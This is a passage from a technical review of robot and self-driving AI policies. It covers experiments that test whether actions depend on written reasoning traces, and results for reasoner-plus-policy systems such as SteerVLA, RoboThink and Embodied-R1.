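DeepThinkVLA also describes an attempt in which the arm dropped some butter. In its next reasoning trace, the policy restated that the butter had to go in the basket, and the arm picked it up again, whereas π0-FAST kept repeating a failed grasp. As with the water bottle in Google's example, a policy might recover this way from the new image alone.

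### Putting the correct trace back

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used the public version of DeepThinkVLA to test whether the arm's actions depend on the content of its reasoning trace. The paper does not state whether that version was trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the results where any dependence came from.

Their edit changes only which objects a text mentions. They could apply it to the instruction, the trace, or both. The main experiment used the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite, with 600 attempts under each condition.

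| Instruction | Trace | Success rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% | – |
| Correct | Edited | 76.5% | 20.8 |
| Edited | The policy's own, based on the edited instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 |
| Edited | The one it would write for the correct instruction | 59.3% | 38.0 |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same wrong instruction and starting positions. Restoring the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points, more than half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. If the trace only repeated an action already determined by the image and instruction, replacing it would not have changed the success rate.

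Trinh and colleagues pre-registered this comparison, meaning that they fixed the test and their prediction before they ran the last condition. The test ranks the ten tasks by how much their success rate changed and adds up the ranks of those that improved. All ten improved, so the sum was the maximum, 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If restoring the trace were equally likely to help or hurt each task, the probability of this result would be

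p = 1 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 32 to 64 points, and the gain varied by task, from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 87 for turning on the stove.

The researchers had also predicted that the correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. Success was 38 points below normal, and they report that the prediction was wrong. The arm's actions depend on its trace, but either the instruction also affects them directly or the conflict between the instruction and the trace disrupts them.

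Restoring the trace both removes a misleading text and supplies a correct one. Removing the misleading text might have recovered some success by itself, because a wrong instruction can still contain clues. For example, only one of the ten tasks involves turning something on. Trinh and colleagues note that an empty trace would separate the two effects, but they did not test one.

Their check on the insertion method is also limited. At a single moment in one task, they reinserted the policy's own trace and found that one of the numbers in the next action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the action's largest movement. They didn't measure how the insertion affects success over whole tasks. The insertion itself adds no information about the goal, so it can't explain why success rose, but it may have changed the size of the gain.

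These results don't show that writing a trace improves the policy in normal use. In the experiment, the restored trace contained information that the instruction had lost. Normally, the policy generates its trace from a correct instruction that it can also use directly. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that hiding the trace lowered success on these same Goal tasks by at most one point. Editing the trace, by contrast, lowered success by 20.8 points in Trinh and colleagues' version. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace also had little effect on its driving, while contradicting it had more.

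### Where the trace matters most

Before the main experiment, Trinh and colleagues edited traces on all forty LIBERO tasks but left the instructions correct. In a related test, Yin and colleagues replaced the trace with random text. The table shows how many points the success rate fell with each change.

| Suite | What language has to supply | Edited trace | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself, because ten tasks share one scene | 19.3 | 36.6 |
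| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Long | Very little, because almost every task has its own scene | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Object | Which object to move, though each task has its own scene | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The Goal suite lost by far the most in both tests. Trinh and colleagues did not plan a statistical test for their forty-task figures, but the pattern is more believable because two research groups found it using two kinds of change.

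All ten tasks in the Goal suite are possible in the same scene, which contains a stove, a cabinet, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and other objects. A policy that guessed the task from the image alone would be right about a tenth of the time. In the Long suite, eight of the nine scenes appear with only one task, so a policy trained on them can recognise the task from the image. Editing the trace lowered the score by only 4.7 points there, although the tasks have more steps. The importance of the text seems to depend more on how many tasks the scene allows than on how long the task is.

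The arm also seems to follow an edit only if the object named in it is in the scene. Trinh and colleagues looked closely at five attempts at one task in which they had edited the trace. In two, the edited text named an object that was present, and the arm went to that object and failed the task. In the other three, the text named something absent, and the arm completed the original task. Five attempts are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a policy that uses its trace to choose among the things it can see.

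### Why driving models often ignore their traces

Robot arms and cars differ in how much the input other than the reasoning trace determines the next action. An arm above a table with six objects could reach for any of them, and its camera images don't show which one the person wants. The instruction names the target, and the trace repeats that name just before the arm moves.

A car on an open road has far fewer choices. Its lane and current speed fix most of its path for the next few seconds, which is why a model without images could plan ordinary drives as well as one with them. The model usually gets any choice of destination from its route information, so the trace doesn't need to supply it. When researchers edited driving traces, the model's other inputs had therefore already nearly determined the answer.

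This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 responded differently to the same edits in the same scenes, so training matters as well as the situation. Robot policies also vary in how much they depend on their traces. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that paired traces from another policy, GraspVLA, with instructions for different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the task in the trace 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction, so it depended on its trace much more than DeepThinkVLA did. The robot and driving tests also use different measures, since the robot tests count completed tasks and the driving tests measure how far a path moves.

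If the explanation is right, a driving model's reasoning trace should matter most when the model has two reasonable options, as it often does in rare events. For example, it might be able to pass an obstacle on either side, or have to choose whether to yield.

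## A separate model that reasons and steers the policy

In most of the policies described so far, one network writes the reasons and chooses the action, and the action may not depend on the reasons. In another design, one model, the reasoner, examines the scene and sends a short message to a second model or program, which turns the message into motion. Papers on three such systems report large gains. In their ablations, most of the gains come from the message and from how the second model learned to use it, and much less comes from written reasoning.

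### What passes between the two models

With x for the inputs, c for the trace and a for the action, as before, and m for the reasoner's message:

p(a, m, c | x) = p(c | x) × p(m | c, x) × p(a | m, x)

The trace c does not appear in the last term, so the reasoning can affect the motion only through the message. The subtasks that π0.5 generates work similarly, but inside one model.

In the earlier example of a fallen tree, the reasoner would send a command to slow down and change lanes. The driving policy's training included many lane changes, so it didn't need to include fallen trees. The reasoner may also keep more of its general knowledge, because it still produces text, as it did in pretraining, and doesn't have to learn to steer. But the policy has to wait for the reasoner's message, and any information that doesn't fit in the message is lost.

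The three systems differ in how closely they follow this plan:

| System | Reasoner | Message | What produces the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerVLA | A small model fine-tuned on driving | A one-sentence command | A driving policy |
| RoboThink | An unmodified general-purpose model | A new instruction or a correction to the motion | A robot policy |
| Embodied-R1 | A small model trained to point | Points in the camera image | A motion planner |

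### SteerVLA's driving commands

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes two copies of the billion-parameter model that SimLingo starts from. The first generates a reasoning trace and a command. The second receives the command, the camera image and the car's recent motion, but not the trace.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the training commands by rewriting SimLingo's commentary labels in at most 20 words each. For each label, it received the car's speed and heading over the next three seconds and added how sharply and in what style the car moved. For example, it might add to a label about slowing for a stop sign that the car brakes hard and shifts slightly to the right. The traces came from the simulator's records of nearby road users, such as a red car one lane to the left travelling at 6.1 metres per second, and contain more description of the scene than reasoning about it.

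To test rare situations, the researchers selected 11 scenario categories from Bench2Drive that they believed to be long-tail, and called them Bench2Drive-LongTail. They don't say whether they chose the categories before seeing any results. The categories cover 80 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The table groups the driving scores, and the rows for the other categories and the remaining routes are calculated from the published averages.

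| Routes | Number | SimLingo | SteerVLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 | 33.8 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 | 17.4 |
| Other eight long-tail categories | 55 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 0.3 |
| All of Bench2Drive-LongTail | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 | 8.0 |
| Rest of Bench2Drive | 140 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 2.9 |

SteerVLA gained more on the long-tail routes than on the rest, but almost all of that gain came from 25 routes where something blocks the way. On those routes the car has to choose between waiting and going around, and one would expect reasoning to help with that choice. SteerVLA scored only 72.1 when another car ran a red light and 76.0 when an emergency vehicle approached, although SimLingo's scores of 71.9 and 70.0 also left room to improve. Both models learned from SimLingo's data, which already covers such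 scenarios.

SimLingo is only an approximate baseline, because it writes a short command of its own before it drives. Gao and colleagues did not test their driving policy with no command at all. Their ablation on the full benchmark has two steps:

- Moving from SimLingo to two models, with SimLingo's original labels, raised the driving score from 85.9 to 88.8.
- Adding the refined commands and the traces together raised it to 90.7.

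About 60% of the gain therefore came before the system had any traces. This could be because the second model doubles the number of parameters, or because one network no longer has to learn both writing and driving. Testing a single model of twice the size would have separated these explanations. The second step changes two things at once, so the traces account for an unknown part of its 1.9-point gain. The researchers don't report how much results vary between runs, and a difference of that size could partly be chance.

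SimLingo with the gate described earlier reached almost the same driving score (90.6) with no second language model.

### RoboThink's corrections

SteerVLA's reasoner is small and fine-tuned, so it's a weak test of whether general knowledge helps. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 without further training. This model, called the agent, watches a robot arm controlled by Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator. Fast-WAM has a world module, which represents how the scene will unfold, and a smaller action module, which produces the motion in short bursts.

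The agent receives recent images, the user's request, and a table comparing the motion the policy commanded with the motion that occurred. If the robot is doing the wrong task, the agent writes a new instruction, and the robot retraces its movements with the gripper open before starting again. If the motion is off, the agent estimates the error, and software turns the estimate into feedback that only the action module reads, such as "push right, slightly".

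A policy has to learn what such feedback means. The researchers ran Fast-WAM on training tasks while adding a hidden offset, or drift, to its commands. The training target was

corrected motion = planned motion − agent's estimate of the drift

For about half of the training examples, they substituted feedback about a different drift and changed the target to match. The same scene then appears with different feedback and different correct motions, so the policy can't predict the correct motion from the scene alone.

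The main tests use simulated LIBERO tasks that the researchers left out of the feedback training, although Fast-WAM had already learned them from demonstrations. Constant drift adds 0.1 to each of the seven numbers in an action. Random drift adds a different offset between −0.1 and 0.1 to each number, and these offsets stay fixed throughout the attempt.

| What goes wrong | Success without the agent | Success with the agent |
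|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 89% |
| Constant drift | 9% | 87% |
| Random drift | 42% | 84% |
| Constant drift that reverses partway | 9% | 71% |
| Extra downward force on a held object | 41% | 59% |
| Reworded request | 51% | 73% |
| Robot receives the wrong task | 0% | 96% |
| Robot receives the wrong object | 53% | 98% |
| User changes the task after the robot starts | 7% | 91% |
| Altered scene (LIBERO-Plus) and random drift | 22% | 58% |
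| Scene changes during the attempt, and random drift | 4% | 20% |

The first three rows are each based on 45 attempts per condition. The gains under drift are far too large to be chance, while the agent succeeds in only about three fewer attempts when nothing is wrong. Across all 50 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, the agent raised success from 12% to 74% under constant drift and from 31% to 56% under random drift.

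The agent slows the robot down. Each call takes about eight seconds, during which the robot holds still, and a successful attempt takes a median of 55 seconds. When the policy succeeds without the agent, it takes 11 seconds.

### What produced RoboThink's gain

Opus did much better when it steered the policy than when it controlled the arm directly by writing code, so access to a more capable model does not fully explain the improvement. With direct control, it succeeded in 53% of attempts under constant drift and 58% under random drift, and each success took over two minutes.

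Extra training data does not explain the gain either. The versions in the next table all use the same agent and learned from the same eighth of the episodes.

| Version | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback text | 0% | 22% |
| Both modules read the feedback | 2% | 42% |
| Only the action module reads it | 22% | 53% |
| + markers separating feedback from the instruction | 47% | 56% |
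| + substituted feedback in training | 82% | 80% |

The agent is the same throughout, so these differences come from the interface. The researchers found that feedback disturbs the world module's representation of the scene, which would explain why keeping feedback out of that module helps.

The agent may not need to reason to estimate the drift. In one example, its table covers two bursts of motion. Subtracting the commanded rotation from the actual one and averaging gives errors of 7.0, 7.0 and 6.8 degrees around the three axes. The true drift was equal on all three, so simple arithmetic recovers it well. With a language model that saw only the table and no images, success still reached 78% and 76%. Subtracting Opus's estimates directly from the untrained policy's commands gave 84% and 93%, with no feedback text for the policy to read. Zhang and colleagues do not report a baseline in which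 a short program estimates the drift by averaging. Such a program might do as well as the agent, so the drift results provide little evidence about reasoning in rare scenes.

The wrong-task tests have a different limitation. Only the agent knows what the user wants, so the improvement shows that the agent can pass on information the policy could not have worked out for itself. Without help, the robot still fetched the right object in 53% of attempts when it was given the name of the wrong one, probably because it had learned to recognise the task from the scene, as other LIBERO policies do.

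The best evidence that general knowledge helps comes from reworded requests, because the policy and the agent receive the same words. For example, the agent rewrites "The stove needs to be on now" as "turn on the stove". With feedback about motion alone, the policy succeeded in 57% of attempts, and rewriting the request raised this to 73%. A second policy, which had no feedback training, improved from 76% to 90%. With about 90 attempts per condition, both differences exceed two standard errors.

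The tests in altered scenes also include a random drift. The researchers give no results for those scenes without the drift, so the agent may have helped there only by correcting it.

### Embodied-R1's points

The reasoning model can also send the policy coordinates. *Embodied-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to mark four kinds of target in an image: an object, an empty space, a useful part such as a handle, or a path of eight points along which an object should move. The model writes a reasoning trace before it gives the points.

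A depth camera supplies the distance Z to each point. Software then inverts the camera equation used for ERVLA's labels:

X = (u − c) × Z / f

If the focal length f is 600 pixels, a point that appears 120 pixels to the right of the image centre c and is half a metre away lies 10 centimetres to the right of the camera's axis. A conventional planner computes a collision-free movement to the target, or the arm follows the eight-point path. The same model can guide different arms because the points describe the scene and not the robot.

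The researchers tested the system zero-shot (without training on the test tasks). In SimplerEnv, a simulator of real robot set-ups, it succeeded in 56.2% of 96 attempts, compared with 41.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. SoFar, another system built from separate parts, reached 53.8%, only about two attempts fewer. On eight tasks with a real robot arm, the version that follows a path averaged 87.5% success over 46 attempts. FSD, a 13-billion-parameter pointing model that reasons in a fixed format, averaged 25.0%, so model size can't explain the lead.

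An ablation on two pointing benchmarks separates the effect of the written reasoning from that of the training method. Scores are the percentage of points that landed in the correct region.

| Training | Writes a trace | Where2Place | VABench-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | 36.9 | 50.5 |
| Imitation | Yes | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 65.5 | 65.4 |

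Reinforcement learning added 10 to 26 points. Once the model had been trained this way, having it write a trace added only 2.5 and 4.9 points. Reinforcement learning probably helped so much because many points in an empty space are equally good, and it rewards any of them, whereas imitation penalises all but the labelled one. Yuan and colleagues did not run the version without traces on a robot.

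The successor model, *Embodied-R1.5* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that pointing needs little written reasoning. Its training rewarded only the final answer and its format, and the model could choose whether to reason. It learned to point with almost no reasoning, because extra text brought no extra reward, but it still reasoned at length in writing for planning tasks. On seven RoboTwin 2.0 tasks that the researchers chose, this 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 65.0% of the time without training on that benchmark, compared with 72.9% for π0.5, which was fine-tuned on 400 demonstrations of each task.

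Points can also guide a learned policy. When the original Embodied-R1 supplied paths to a small policy on LIBERO, average success rose from 64.4% to 79.4%, with the largest gains on multi-step tasks. The researchers did not compare these paths with ones from a model that writes no reasoning trace, so the gain may come from adding a much more capable vision-language model rather than from its reasoning.

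### Where the messages fail

Good advice can make a policy worse if the policy hasn't been trained to use it. When Zhang and colleagues added the agent's feedback to such a policy's instruction, success under random drift fell from 42% to 16%. Without drift, adding a 38-word note with no useful content cut success from 96% to 51%, so the policy was reacting to the presence of extra text, regardless of its content.

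A policy can fail to follow a familiar command when it starts from an unfamiliar position. After three bursts of motion towards the wrong goal, Fast-WAM rarely completed the corrected task unless it first retraced its movements. Retracing isn't an option once a robot has poured out a drink or a car is halfway through a junction. SteerVLA may also fail to recover safely after an early or aggressive lane change. The reasoning model's messages can't give the policy a skill it lacks, and Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the 20% success rate when the scene changes during the attempt.

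Advice can also arrive too late. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds per decision. The simulator waits for it, but on a real road at 50 km/h the car would travel 35 metres in that time. A RoboThink call takes eight seconds, in which the car would travel more than 110 metres, and a car in traffic can't hold still. Calling the reasoner less often reduces the delay but leaves the policy acting on older advice. When the drift reversed, RoboThink's agent at first reported the change one call late, and success was 51%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn that the drift might change raised success to 71%.

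Embodied-R1 reasons only once, before the arm moves, which makes it fast (8 to 10 seconds for two simple tasks). But its points become wrong if someone moves the object. Embodied-R1.5 can check progress and generate new points, and in a demonstration it recovered after a person repeatedly moved the plate and the target object. The researchers give no success rate for these demonstrations.

Some motions are hard to describe in a message. RoboThink's feedback has only three sizes: slight, moderate and strong. A point gives a location but not how hard to press or when to twist. In later tests, Embodied-R1 failed all six attempts to open a cabinet door, and its successor succeeded once. For pressing a pump bottle, Embodied-R1's points were used only to locate the bottle, and a separate force-sensing policy trained on 50 demonstrations pressed the pump.
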